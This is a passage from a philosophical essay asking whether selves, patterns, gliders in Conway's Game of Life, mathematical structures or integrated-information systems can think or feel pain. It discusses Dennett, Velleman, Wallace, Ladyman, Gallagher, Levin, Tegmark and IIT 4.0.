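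One of Dennett's own examples raises the same difficulty. A patient with a divided brain, like the man who chose the shovel and the chicken, feels an object in a closed bag with his left hand. The sensation reaches only the right half of his brain, which can't put it into words. If the object is a pencil, he may press the point hard into his palm. Pain signals go to both halves, so the left half gets a hint that the object is sharp, and he starts guessing aloud. Dennett uses the case to argue that normal minds, too, are less unified than people's stories about themselves suggest. But the patient's pain occurred before he had said anything about the pencil, and it helped him find the right word, whereas Holmes suffers nothing, even in the stories, until Conan Doyle writes it down.

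### Who has the toothache?

Suppose a woman has a toothache. If she is the main character of the story that her brain produces, then by van Inwagen's distinction the toothache is only ascribed to her in the story. But she does have it, so either she is not the character but something else, which has the toothache, or nobody has a toothache.

Dennett considers a related worry, that every fictional self needs a real one to invent it, as Ishmael in *Moby-Dick* needed Melville. He asks the reader to imagine a computer that writes novels. When its designers switch it on, it prints "Call me Gilbert", followed by what reads as Gilbert's autobiography. The designers didn't invent Gilbert, and Dennett stipulates that the machine isn't conscious and doesn't think, so Gilbert has no self behind him. Then Dennett gives the machine wheels and a television eye. If someone hits it with a baseball bat, Gilbert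 soon suffers a similar blow in the story. If someone locks it in a closet, it calls "Help me!", and after its release it sends a note signed "Love, Gilbert". Dennett thinks human brains are like this computer. They create a character without knowing that they do, and they need no further self to create it.

The example gives good reason to think that a story about a self can come from something that is not a self, but less reason to think that pain needs no sufferer. By stipulation, nothing in the robot feels anything, so if it prints "That hurt" after the blow with the bat, the sentence is true in Gilbert's story and false of the robot. If people were also like the robot in this respect, "I have a toothache" would be true only in a story, and a dentist's anaesthetic would change the story without relieving any pain.

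When Dennett denies that a further thinker is needed, he might therefore mean that nothing has the thoughts and pains, which is the no-subject reply that some defenders of bundles give. Or he might mean that the woman in the dentist's chair has them and doesn't need a second, inner person to have them for her. The second is the better reading of his theory. Hiller notes in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves* that Dennett accepts that there are human beings, and Dennett himself counts three selves on a park bench because three human beings are sitting there. But on this reading a human being has the toothache, and the self is an abstraction that helps people understand her. The theory would then match the weak claim and would no longer treat the thinker as a character.

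Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, insists that a self is not an illusion. He compares it to dollars, poems and software, which are not made of matter but depend on material things. The comparison helps explain how selves could exist without being parts of brains. It doesn't explain how a self could be in pain, since a poem about toothache also depends on paper or somebody's memory but feels no pain. *Literature and the Narrative Self* takes the claim that we are characters in our own stories as literally as possible and concludes that the claim does "mistake life for art".

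### The narrator who acts on the story

"The Self as Narrator", reprinted in Velleman's *Self to Self* (2020), accepts much of Dennett's theory but denies that the character is unreal. Dennett's robot fits its story to its life. Velleman points out that a robot clever enough to send a thank-you note could also act to match its story. It could announce "I'm going into the closet, don't lock the door", and then go in because it had said so.

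Velleman supposes that one of the robot's routines is steering it towards the supply closet for new batteries, while another is steering it to the library to fetch a book for a professor. A third part of the robot, which composes the story, keeps track of both and also tends to make the robot do what the story describes. If it prints "I'm heading for the library", that tendency tips the balance, and the robot goes to the library. If it had printed "I'm heading for the closet", that would have come true instead. The narrator can therefore choose between the two sentences, and it picks the one that makes better sense as the next step in the story. Velleman argues that this amounts to deciding for a reason.

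Velleman believes that people do the same. Someone dithering in the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home", and saying it gets her out of her chair. He also cites experiments. Far more people predict that they will vote than usually do, but those who make the prediction vote at a higher rate than average. In other studies, experimenters artificially aroused subjects, who then acted annoyed or euphoric depending on which feeling they believed they had. Attempts to repeat some of these results have had mixed success, but the office example is familiar from everyday life.

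Velleman calls the self's story both "fictive", in the sense of invented, and true. He says that "we really are the characters whom we invent". The thing that fits the description of Gilbert is the robot, and "Gilbert" is its name, so Velleman rules out the reading that an abstract object has come to life. Menary classes Dennett and Velleman together as holding that the narrative self is an abstraction, but the label suits Dennett better. Velleman's robot is a concrete thing that rolls down corridors, and the story is about it in the way that an honest autobiography is about its author. Velleman therefore answers the objection about characters by attributing their thoughts to something that isn't merely a character.

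A toothache shows the limit of this answer. When the woman says "I'm going to the dentist", saying so may help make it true, but "I have a toothache" was true before she said it. Telling herself that her tooth is fine may lead her to complain less or carry on with her work, since people do act on what they say about their feelings, but the tooth will go on hurting. Velleman recognises limits of this kind. If someone's motives for staying are too strong, saying "I'm leaving" has no effect, and if she was certain to leave anyway, it only reports what will happen. He also sets consciousness aside early in the essay as just one aspect of being a self. His theory is meant to explain what makes someone an agent who decides, not what makes her a subject of pain.

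Stories are also a poor guide to personal identity. If a brain produces "She woke with a toothache; by noon the pain had gone", the words don't settle whether the pain left the same woman or the second clause is about another. Dennett welcomes some of this freedom. He thinks that when a person's behaviour makes better sense as the work of two characters, as may happen in multiple personality disorder, there are two selves and no deeper fact to discover. Lynne Rudder Baker's *Making sense of ourselves* (2016) argues against him that self-narrative can't account for personal identity by itself. Velleman agrees. Most of what we do, such as scratching an itch or answering the phone, never gets into a life story. He cut his finger with a pocketknife in 1959 and later typed his essay, and he doesn't think any single story makes him the person who did both.

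Gilbert was imaginary, but people now talk every day to programs that use the word "I". In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose describing such a program as playing a character, so that we can say what the character believes or wants without assuming that the program believes or wants anything. In one of their examples, a program playing twenty questions claims to have thought of an object. It need not have settled on one, and if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Before it names an object, there is no fact about which one the character has in mind, just as there is no fact about Holmes's mole. In van Inwagen's terms, "the assistant is thinking of an object" is true as an ascription to a character, which leaves open whether any candidate for the subject,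 such as the model or the virtual instance, has a thought. Shanahan doesn't take the role-play description to prove that none of them does. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he draws on Wittgenstein's later work to ask whether it could ever make sense to call something conscious if it is role-playing.

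## Gliders, tigers and organisms: patterns as concrete things

Some defenders of pattern theories think the objection fails at once. They argue that animals and people are patterns, and that animals and people think, so some patterns think. They mean patterns that turn up at particular places, last for a while and have effects, not patterns like melodies or fictional characters. Their favourite example comes from a game the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970.

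### What moves when a glider moves

Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. Every cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. At each tick, all the cells update by the same rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on next, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell will be off. The player chooses the starting position and makes no moves after that.

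The table follows a glider, a group of five cells that are on, through four ticks. Black circles are cells that are on.

| Row | Start | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ○●○○ | ○○○○ | ○○○○ | ○○○○ | ○○○○ |
| 2 | ○○●○ | ●○●○ | ○○●○ | ○●○○ | ○○●○ |
| 3 | ●●●○ | ○●●○ | ●○●○ | ○○●● | ○○○● |
| 4 | ○○○○ | ○●○○ | ○●●○ | ○●●○ | ○●●● |

At the start, the cell at the top has only one neighbour on, so it goes off. The cell at the left of the second row is off but has three neighbours on, so it comes on. After four ticks the original shape is back, one cell further down and to the right. After eight ticks the glider has none of the cells it began with, though no cell has moved, because a cell is a place on the grid.

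Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks whether there are really gliders that move, or only moving patterns of cell states, or only the appearance of motion on a screen. *The Existence of Software* holds that the cells stay put and the motion belongs to a higher-level object. Steinhart (2012), in *Ontology in the Game of Life*, tries out seven definitions of a glider and ends with a chain of stages in which each stage produces the next by the rule of the game and the shapes repeat in a fixed cycle. A glider can't be a region of the grid with a certain shape, because the cells in that region might all be off, and it can't be five cells that are on at one moment, because a glider lasts longer than that.

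A glider is either a particular thing that consists of different cells at different times or a particular event that spreads across the grid, like the wave that goes round a stadium when spectators stand up and sit down in turn. It can't be the cycle of shapes or the cells, because it moves and they don't. The cycle is a type, which every glider on every grid goes through. Whether the glider is a thing or an event, it has a location and a beginning when a computer runs the game. It may also have an end, since a glider that runs into a configuration called an eater is gone in four ticks. So the glider is concrete, and the weak claim, that nothing abstract can think, gives no reason to deny that something like a glider could think.

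Gliders also seem to resemble people. Unlike a violin, which keeps its wood from one tune to the next, a glider carries no material with it. Runestone Academy's *Realism* points out that people aren't made of the same cells over time either, and that we give personal names to hurricanes, which are patterns of air flow.

*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* attributes possible knowledge of its surroundings to a glider. It divides the disturbances a glider can meet into those that destroy it and those that don't, and infers what the glider could know from its reactions to the second group. This is at most a technical sense of "know", since a puddle also recovers from some disturbances and not others, and we don't say it knows about any of them.

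### Bars and noise

Dennett's test for a real pattern comes from information theory. He prints several pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars, but the program that made the pictures also changed some dots at random. One way to send such a picture exactly is to list all 900 dots, using one bit for each to record whether it is black or white. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than this full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

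Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the bars and the method for correcting errors. It takes 10 bits to specify the position of one wrong dot, since ten bits distinguish 1,024 positions. If nine dots are wrong, the description takes 100 + 9 × 10 = 190 bits, and the bars are a real pattern by a wide margin. If 225 dots are wrong, a quarter of the picture, this method takes 2,350 bits, and it would be better to send the full list. But a more efficient code for the errors needs only about

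900 × (−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*))

bits, where *p* is the share of wrong dots. For a quarter, that is about 730 bits. The whole description then takes 830, so the bars still pass the test. When half the dots are wrong, the errors alone take 900 bits and there is no pattern left to find.

Dennett's main purpose is to defend the reality of beliefs. He regards them as real because describing people by their beliefs and desires compresses an enormous amount of detail. For example, if someone throws a brick at a man, we don't need to trace any light from the brick to the man's eye to predict that he will duck.

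This gives a pattern theory of the self less support than it may seem to. If Dennett is right, a belief is a pattern in what somebody does, but it doesn't follow that the believer is a pattern. A limp, for example, is a pattern in how a man walks, but it isn't the thing that walks.

Another of Dennett's examples comes closer to a pattern that thinks. In principle, someone could build a chess computer on the Life grid out of gliders and eaters. It would have about ten trillion cells and, if each cell were a millimetre wide, would be three kilometres across. An observer who knew what it was could ignore the cells and predict its next move by asking what a good player would do. The configuration itself is the chess player, so if playing chess requires beliefs about chess, this concrete pattern has such beliefs.

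Whether a pattern can have beliefs depends on what a belief requires, and Dennett requires little beyond successful interpretation. Two people might interpret a woman called Ella differently and both predict her behaviour well for years, though only one expects her to decide to kill herself. Dennett accepts the surprising consequence that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. It is much harder to accept that there might be no fact about whether Ella is in pain.

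### Wallace's tiger

In *Everett and Structure*, Wallace (2002) applies Dennett's idea to animals. The basic theories of physics don't mention tigers, and predicting a hunt from the molecules would mean solving about 10³⁵ equations at once. A zoologist does far better by talking about tigers, deer and camouflage. Wallace concludes that tigers are real because theories that include them explain and predict so much. His slogan is "A tiger is any pattern which behaves as a tiger." Such a pattern can lose a hair and remain the same tiger. It also extends over time, because a tiger differs from a lifelike model in what it does rather than in its shape.

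The slogan comes from a defence of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. In Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat shares a box with a device that releases poison if an atom decays. The atom may be in a superposition, a combination of having decayed and not having decayed. According to the equations, the contents of the box are then in a combination of a state with a live cat and a state with a dead one. Wallace holds that there are now two cats, one alive and one dead, and that it is meaningless to say that a single cat is in a superposition.

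The example shows that Wallace uses "pattern" to mean an instance rather than a type. If a cat were a type, the same cat would be both alive and dead, the kind of contradiction Olson found in the view that the program Think 1.3 thinks. The weak claim therefore doesn't apply to Wallace's cats.

He extends the slogan to people, saying that an observer is any pattern that behaves like an observer. Here he relies on functionalism, which he says he won't try to defend. He also allows his readers to say that a chess computer only "pseudo-believes" things, since the description would be just as useful. So his test supports the existence of tigers and people as patterns, but it takes a further theory to show that anything which behaves like them has feelings.

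### Everything is a pattern

James Ladyman and Don Ross extended the idea to all objects in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman states the principle as "to be is to be a real pattern", where a real pattern is something we need in order to predict and explain how the world behaves. Wallace's tigers are patterns in an underlying quantum state, but Ladyman and Ross don't assume that patterns are ultimately made of some bottom level of stuff. On their view, an electron is therefore as much a pattern as a tiger is.

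This makes it easy to say that people are patterns, but only because everything is a real pattern, including a stone. A critic who says that patterns can't think would have to agree that he is a real pattern that thinks, but he could then ask what distinguishes him from the stone.

Ladyman and Ross exclude some patterns as unreal, but McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that they can't. Any set of measurements *E* can be split into a pattern *A* and a remainder *R*, because for any *A* there is some *R* that makes up the difference. Scientists often split the same data in several ways. Oceanographers, for example, find one pattern in the height of the sea that comes from the Earth's rotation, another from uneven gravity, and others from tides and winds. Since causes in the world produced all the data, McAllister infers that some of those causes produced *A*, and therefore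 that every pattern is real.

The inference looks doubtful, because a sum can have a cause even if the numbers someone splits it into don't each have one. If my shopping comes to £7, I can write the total as £100 plus −£93, but nothing in my bag costs £100. If McAllister is right, though, the pattern theorist has a bigger problem. A woman's body would then display endlessly many patterns, all of them real, so the theorist could not pick out the one that is the woman by saying that it is real.

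### What does the hunting?

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that patterns hunt. A hunting tiger tightens its muscles and sinks its claws into a deer, but an arrangement has no muscles or claws. "The pattern hunts" may only mean that some matter with a tiger's arrangement hunts. Ladyman himself says that a higher-level thing acts through its parts.

The defender can reply that the tiger isn't its matter either, since a tiger, like a person, replaces much of its matter over the years. So the critic needs to explain what does the hunting if it is neither an arrangement nor a fixed collection of atoms.

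Peter van Inwagen gave such an account in *Material Beings* (1990). He held that several things make up a larger object only if their activity constitutes a life. A carbon atom from the sugar in a woman's tea becomes part of her when it joins the activity that constitutes her life, and stops being part of her when she breathes it out. The activity of a table's particles doesn't constitute a life, so he concluded that strictly speaking there are no tables, only particles arranged like tables. Someone who believes in tables can still accept what he says about organisms. On his view, a life is an event, and the organism living it is what thinks.

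Van Inwagen's organism and Wallace's tiger are both concrete things that exchange matter with their surroundings and die. For Wallace, a later pattern is the same one as an earlier pattern if the earlier one largely caused it and a continuous series of gradually changing patterns connects them. A tiger in the forest meets this condition for as long as it lives. The two philosophers would agree about which thing hunts, when it gets hungry and when it is dead, so in this case the dispute over whether to call it a pattern is verbal.

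It also doesn't help anyone who hopes to survive by having their brain scanned and copied. The data that a scanner sends down a cable doesn't behave like a tiger or a person, so the series of tigers or people has a gap in it. By Wallace's condition, the copy at the other end is therefore at best a doubtful case of survival.

The two descriptions have different implications for whether a simulated tiger could feel hunger. Suppose a computer simulates every cell of a tiger, together with a forest and some deer. The simulated tiger stalks the deer and sleeps after meals. Wallace points out that functionalism implies that an accurate enough simulation of a conscious being is itself conscious. If functionalism is true and tigers are conscious, then something in the computer feels hunger. On van Inwagen's account, nothing in the computer is alive, because nothing in the simulation takes in matter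 and gives it out again. So the computer contains no tiger, or any other organism that could be hungry.

The weak claim can't settle this case, because the simulated tiger, like a glider on a screen, would be something concrete that happens in a set of circuits. It's also unclear what the strong claim implies. Wittgenstein's test was whether a thing behaves like a living being, and the result seems to depend on whether we apply it to the tiger on the screen or to the metal cabinet behind it.

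Ladyman's criticism of the Game of Life gives a reason to side with van Inwagen here, though Ladyman doesn't offer it as a view about simulated animals. He thinks gliders are a misleading model of living things because they have no causal powers of their own. The cells of the grid don't really act on one another, since the machinery that makes the game work is in the computer. An organism, by contrast, has to exploit physics and chemistry to stay alive. By the same reasoning, the simulated tiger doesn't live on simulated deer, because it lasts as long as the computer has power, whether or not it catches any.

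A functionalist can answer that hunger depends on how a system is organised, not on what keeps it running. This disagreement is about what it takes to feel something, and it would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "pattern".

### A self that includes feelings

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher proposed a "pattern theory of self" in a 2013 paper and developed it in his book *The Self and Its Disorders* (2024). On his theory, a self is a pattern made up of many kinds of process, including bodily processes, the experience of being the one who acts, moods and emotions, relations with other people, habits of thought, and the stories people tell about themselves. The mixture varies between people and over a lifetime.

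The theory suits psychiatry well. Depression may affect a man's mood, how he moves, whom he sees and what he says about his past, and each of these changes can make the others worse. A doctor who thought of the self only as a brain, or only as a story, would probably miss some of this.

Gallagher counts feeling as one element of the pattern that makes up the self. But if the self is a pattern of processes, it only includes a person's sadness, and something else is sad. Critics raise the same objection to bundle theories when they say that a dance doesn't dance. Gallagher adds bodily processes to the mental ones, but this doesn't help, because the process of breathing isn't the thing that breathes.

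Gallagher could say that "the self" means the living human being in whom these processes go on. A human being can be sad. But then the list of elements describes what a human being does and undergoes, and that human being isn't identical with the pattern the elements form. Gallagher could accept this without giving up much, because he is mainly interested in how the elements influence one another. A psychiatrist could use the theory without deciding what the subject of the sadness is.

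Critics have more often complained that the theory is only a list. Miriam Kyselo argued in 2014 that it doesn't explain what holds the elements together in one individual, and Majid Davoody Beni made a similar complaint in 2016. Gallagher and Anya Daly replied in 2018 that the elements affect one another over time. They suggested that researchers can find out how by studying psychiatric and neurological disorders, in which the connections between the elements go wrong.

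Beni's own theory borrows from the philosophy of physics. Structural realists, who include Ladyman, hold that science describes the structure of the world, and some add that the world is nothing but structure. In his 2016 paper and in *Structuring the Self* (2019), Beni argues that a self is likewise a structure rather than a substance. He hopes to unite theories that reduce the self to brain processes with theories, like Gallagher's, that also include the body and other people.

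"Structure" is ambiguous in the same way as "pattern". A structure that two brains share is a type, which can't start aching at four o'clock, though an individual organism with that structure can. Beni might answer that, if structural realism is true, the organism is nothing but structure too. But a structure that two organisms could share still differs from one that began with a particular birth and will end with a particular death. Only the second could have a toothache, and it is hard to say how it differs from an organism.

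### Thoughts that think

The biologist Michael Levin goes further than Gallagher or Beni. In an essay that Marshall sets out to rebut in *Patterns can't explain life's complexity*, Levin argues that something without a body could think, and that a thought may not be a different kind of thing from whatever thinks it. People usually regard a thinker as a thing and a thought as something that happens in it. Levin instead proposes a scale from fleeting thoughts, through obsessive thoughts and the separate personalities of some psychiatric patients, to ordinary human minds. He suggests that patterns anywhere on the scale might be agents to some degree.

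Fields and Levin (2025), in *Thoughts and thinkers*, give a theoretical basis for this. They argue that in biology "objects" and "processes" are interchangeable at every scale. An observer can recognise an object again only if some of its features persist, and a process can persist too. A whirlpool, for instance, is both an object for a swimmer to avoid and a process in the river. They link persistence with memory, and describe an embryo's growth into its adult form as the construction of memory. They also recommend that doctors and engineers communicate with living tissue in ways that suit its scale, instead of manipulating its components.

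Experiments on flatworms suggest what they mean. A flatworm that loses its head and tail normally grows a new head at one end and a new tail at the other. Levin and his colleagues briefly soaked such fragments in a chemical that blocks the electrical connections between cells, and some grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut off both heads in plain water, the worms grew two heads again, though nobody had altered their genes. Levin concludes that an electrical pattern in the tissue stores the shape the worm will rebuild.

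In another experiment, from 2013, Tal Shomrat and Levin let flatworms get used to feeding in a dish with a rough floor and then cut off their heads. The worms grew new heads and brains. After one short reminder session, they began feeding in the rough dish sooner than worms that had never been trained. Some trace of the training had evidently survived outside the brain.

These results are evidence that a worm's body stores information in more ways than biologists once assumed, but they can be described without treating any pattern as a thinker. The worm learned about the dish, lost its head, grew another and still remembered something, and its body was there throughout. An experiment that favoured Levin's description would have to separate the pattern from the body. Suppose researchers trained an animal, and the electrical pattern then moved out of the tissue it started in, as a glider leaves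 its cells behind, and affected new tissue as if that tissue had been trained. That would be some reason to say that the pattern had learned, but the pattern might instead have only carried information from one piece of tissue to another.

Levin also tells a story in which creatures from the centre of the Earth, far denser than anything we know, come up to the surface. To them our bodies are as thin as gas. One of their scientists reports that some patterns in the gas hold together for about eighty years and seem to do things on purpose, and the others answer that patterns in a gas can't be agents. They would be wrong about us, so the story is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a candidate just by calling it "only a pattern in a medium". But the visitors are wrong about human beings, who are organisms however they look to the visitors, and this gives no reason to think that an obsessive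 thought is an agent too.

The step from objects and processes to thinkers and thoughts is also weaker than it looks. Suppose Fields and Levin are right, and a woman is as much a process as an object, and her worry about the gas bill is as much an object as a process. She still has the worry, and it has her only in the figurative sense that a worry can take hold of someone. This relation makes her the thinker, and redescribing her and the worry doesn't change it. Levin puts obsessive thoughts further along his scale, perhaps because they can keep coming back, push out other thoughts and resist efforts to forget them, but a worry that does all this still isn't itself worried about the bill.

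Biologists and others have published replies. *Balancing objects and processes* (2025), a comment in the same journal, praises the ambition to combine static and dynamic views of life in one framework, but raises practical reservations and argues for pluralism in biology. Marshall objects to Levin's claims that patterns are alive and that all life forms and thoughts are living patterns.

Levin has more recently suggested that bodies and machines may express patterns that exist independently of them, as mathematical truths seem to exist whether or not anyone writes them down. Unlike a glider or a flatworm's electrical state, such a pattern would have no location and would never change, so the weak claim would apply to it.

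## Mathematical structures said to be conscious

In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the whole physical world is an abstract mathematical structure and that people are parts of it. People who say that nothing abstract can think usually assume that human beings are concrete. If Tegmark is right, that assumption and the weak claim are both false, because everything that thinks is abstract.

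### Two numbers and a light switch

By a mathematical structure, Tegmark means a set of abstract entities with relations between them. One of his examples has only two entities, 0 and 1, and an operation that works like addition except that 1 + 1 = 0:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1, 1 + 1 = 0.

Adding even and odd numbers has the same structure as operating a light switch. Let 0 stand for an even number or for leaving the switch alone, and 1 for an odd number or for flipping it. Even plus odd makes odd, and one flip changes the light whether or not the switch is otherwise left alone. Odd plus odd makes even, and two flips leave the light as it was. The symbols are only labels, and there is nothing more to the entity called 1 than how it relates to itself and to 0.

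Tegmark starts from the assumption that a physical world exists independently of humans. A complete description of it would have to make sense to aliens or future computers that lack our concepts, so it couldn't use words like "particle", which he calls baggage. Without this baggage, only entities and the relations between them remain, and these make up a mathematical structure. Tegmark counts two structures whose relations match exactly as the same structure, so he concludes that the world *is* this mathematical structure and isn't merely described by it.

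The last step is doubtful. The switch in the hall and the switch in the bedroom match in the way described, but they are two switches, and neither is a pair of numbers. Tegmark can answer that this match omits most facts about them, such as where they are, and that he means a match that omits nothing. But a match of relations omits nothing only if the world consists entirely of relations, which is what he needs to show. He says that any further ingredient would have no observable effects. *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"* (2009) objects that an object's mathematical description doesn't capture all of its physical content, and that Tegmark may be confusing the world we observe with Plato's world of ideas. Tegmark's argument may show that physics needs to mention only relations, but it doesn't follow that nothing else exists.

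Still, Tegmark can reverse the critic's argument by saying that he is an abstract structure and he thinks, so some abstract structures think. This argument is as valid as the original, so pointing out that structures are abstract isn't enough to refute him. The critic has to rely on the reasons for the weak claim, namely that thinkers change and have effects.

### A film that never changes

Tegmark agrees that a mathematical structure never changes and doesn't exist in time. He says that if history were a film, the structure would be the whole videotape. Time is one of the structure's dimensions. Seen from outside, a particle moving at a constant speed is a straight strand, like uncooked spaghetti, and two orbiting particles are two strands wound around each other. An observer, which he calls a self-aware substructure, is a thick bundle of strands tangled in a way that corresponds to storing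 and processing information. Its perceptions lie one after another along its length, and it experiences them as time passing.

The equation *x* = 2*t*, for example, describes a particle that moves two metres every second. The set of pairs (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 4) and so on never changes, but *x* is 2 when *t* is 1 and 4 when *t* is 2. On this view, the particle's motion is nothing more than *x* having different values at different times. Likewise, a woman whose tooth hurts from four o'clock until six is a long bundle with a painful stretch between those times.

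Many people who think the universe is concrete accept the block universe view, on which the past, present and future are equally real and history as a whole never changes. Anyone who accepts that view can't object that Tegmark's structure never changes as a whole. An online essay, *Several Arguments Against the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis*, argues that our experience of time's movement requires something "on top of" a mathematical description of every moment at once. If so, the same objection applies to the block universe, whether or not it is mathematical.

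A more specific objection is that not all variation is change. A line on a graph may climb towards the right, but nothing on the paper moves. Even if one dimension of a structure has all the formal features of time, a critic can ask whether it *is* time. Causation raises the same question. In Newton's theory, the state of the planets on Monday determines their state on Tuesday, but 2 + 2 also determines 4 without making anything happen. Tegmark has to say that time and causation are nothing more than the right patterns of relations. Some philosophers who don't share his view of mathematics already believe this about causation. The usual reasons for the weak claim therefore don't refute him without a further argument about time and causation. They still apply to the number seven, which contains nothing like a history.

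Tegmark's view also avoids the contradiction that Olson found in the view that a program thinks. Tegmark writes that if space is infinite, an identical copy of you probably lives about 10 to the power 10²⁹ metres away. If you were a type, you and the copy would be one person. But Tegmark gives the copy its own location, so he must be distinguishing people by their places in the larger structure. In the same way, the stretches of the number line from 2 to 3 and from 7 to 8 are exactly alike but still two stretches. His observers are particular parts of an abstract structure, so one can be happy while another is not.

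### The universe on a memory stick

It is less clear what makes one part of a structure aware and another not. In an earlier paper, *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, Tegmark counts a substructure as self-aware if it thinks that it is self-aware. This criterion doesn't help someone who doubts that the substructure thinks at all. The later paper's remark about storing and processing information is more helpful, but it makes the hypothesis depend on the further theory that the right kind of information processing is enough for awareness.

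Tegmark distinguishes a structure that is aware from a description of one. In his view, all mathematical structures exist in the same sense as our universe, so any structure that contains an observer is, for that observer, a physically real world. He thinks it would be absurd if storing the complete history of such a world on a memory stick made any difference to whether that world was real. The stick feels nothing, and if people suffer in the world it describes, they suffer whether or not anyone writes the file. The stick also holds a different structure from the one it describes. For instance, his code for the two-element example is a row of eleven digits, 11220000110.

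If all mathematical structures exist, then all mathematically possible suffering happens to somebody, and nobody can prevent any of it. A critical review of Tegmark's later book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, calls the idea that all structures exist "spectacularly empty". Tegmark replies to such complaints that the hypothesis predicts we should find ourselves in a fairly typical universe among those with observers like us. But he admits that nobody yet knows how to count the observers. *And the math will set you free* (2015) points out a further difficulty. If structures can contain simulations of universes like ours, observers may be infinitely more likely to live in the simulations.

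One of Tegmark's examples suggests why pain is hard to find in a mathematical structure. Some people suppose that "God created Adam and Eve" describes such a structure. He answers that without the meanings of the words, all that remains is one entity in some relation to two others. "Rosa's tooth hurts" would lose its reference to pain in the same way. To get the pain back, he would have to add entities and relations until something in the structure hurt. *Several Arguments Against the Mathematical Universe Hypothesis* accepts that a mathematical object might be conscious, but takes the existence of good and bad feelings as evidence against the hypothesis.

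Tegmark describes a small structure that makes the worry more precise. It has three elements, two of which can swap places without changing any of the relations, so nothing in the structure distinguishes them. If pleasure and pain had interchangeable roles like these, nothing could make one of them the pain. In people their roles differ, since pain makes us pull away and pleasure makes us carry on. Tegmark can say that the difference between the two feelings is a difference of this kind. Functionalists say something similar, but usually about physical systems in which something actually pulls away.

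To make the idea easier to accept, Tegmark imagines a video game character who believes that the objects around it are made of "stuff". The character would be wrong, but the computer running the game really is made of stuff. *Refuting the Metaphysics of Wolfram and Tegmark* (2024) reasonably asks for an example that doesn't need the computer, because the story shows that observers could be wrong about what their world is made of, but not that observers could exist if nothing were made of anything. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends the possibility of conscious machines, but it also rules out static descriptions and requires a physical system that realises the right causal organisation.

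### Two lamps and three coin counters

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, also connects consciousness with structures. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, state that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects. But they also hold that "to be is to have cause–effect power". By this they mean that a thing exists physically only if it can both affect things and be affected, so a number such as seven does not exist physically.

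The theory begins with features that its supporters think every experience must have, such as being a unified whole, and looks for matching features in the way the parts of a physical system affect one another. Suppose two lamps swap states at every tick, so that each is on next if the other is on now. At present only the left one is on, so it is certain that only the right one will be on next. The theory measures this effect by

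*p* × log₂(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the probability of the next state given the present one, and *q* is its average probability over all the states the lamps could be in now. Here *p* is 1 and *q* is 1/4, which gives two bits. If an electrician rewires the lamps so that each simply keeps its own state, the result is again two bits. But now no wire runs between the lamps, and dividing the pair makes no difference to what happens. The second pair has no integration, so it can't have a single experience. The first pair does lose something if anyone cuts either wire.

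Parts of an integrated system may be integrated too, so the theory picks out the set of parts that is more integrated than any set overlapping it. Within that set, some groups of parts have causes and effects of their own. The theory identifies an experience with the structure formed by these groups and the relations between them, which are the ways their causes and effects overlap. With only six on-off parts, there can be up to 63 such groups and 2⁶³ − 1 relations (about nine billion billion).

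Albantakis and colleagues compare three devices that open a tollgate after eight coins. Each has three on-off parts and goes through eight overall states in the same order, but they are wired differently. The total integrated information is 21.01 in one device and 3.64 in another. The third divides into three separate systems, because one of its parts affects the other two but they don't affect it. So the three devices do the same thing but would not have the same experiences, if they had any.

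The theory implies that a computer could run a perfect simulation of a brain without feeling anything like what the brain feels. *Consciousness* (2014) compares this to simulating a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The computer itself is real, but its circuits would probably form many tiny systems with very little integration, whatever program it ran. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain whose parts affected one another much as neurons do would be conscious. The theory also allows that a completely inactive system could have an experience, provided its parts could still affect one another. The theory therefore fits the weak claim but not the strong one, because the inactive system isn't alive and doesn't behave like a living thing.

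A functionalist can reject the comparison with the star. Although a simulated star has no gravity, simulating a calculation means performing it, and experience may be more like calculation than gravity. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* argues that anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must say what structure is missing and why consciousness needs it. Supporters of integrated information theory answer that the missing structure is integrated wiring. They infer the need for it from the unity of experience, and present this as an inference to a good explanation, not as a proof. Measures inspired by the theory help distinguish conscious patients from unconscious ones, but this doesn't test the theory's implications for computers, and fully calculating integrated information is feasible only for systems with a few parts.

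### Who has the toothache?

Experiences can have a structure. For example, colours form a circle in which orange lies between red and yellow. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) proposes that a mathematical structure is a structure *of* experience only if something in experience corresponds to it. This correspondence doesn't imply that the circle is an experience or that it sees colours.

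If an experience *is* a structure, it doesn't follow that the structure *has* the experience, just as a dance doesn't itself dance. The first claim is about what a toothache, for example, consists of, and the second is about who has the toothache.

Integrated information theory identifies an experience with a structure. This must be a particular instance of the structure, because two identical coin counters would have two experiences if they had any, and a laptop doesn't have a counter's experience just by calculating the counter's structure. Albantakis and colleagues sometimes write of the experience *of* a system, which suggests that the system, such as a group of neurons, has the experience. If so, the subject is a concrete thing, and the theory doesn't support the idea that a pattern feels.

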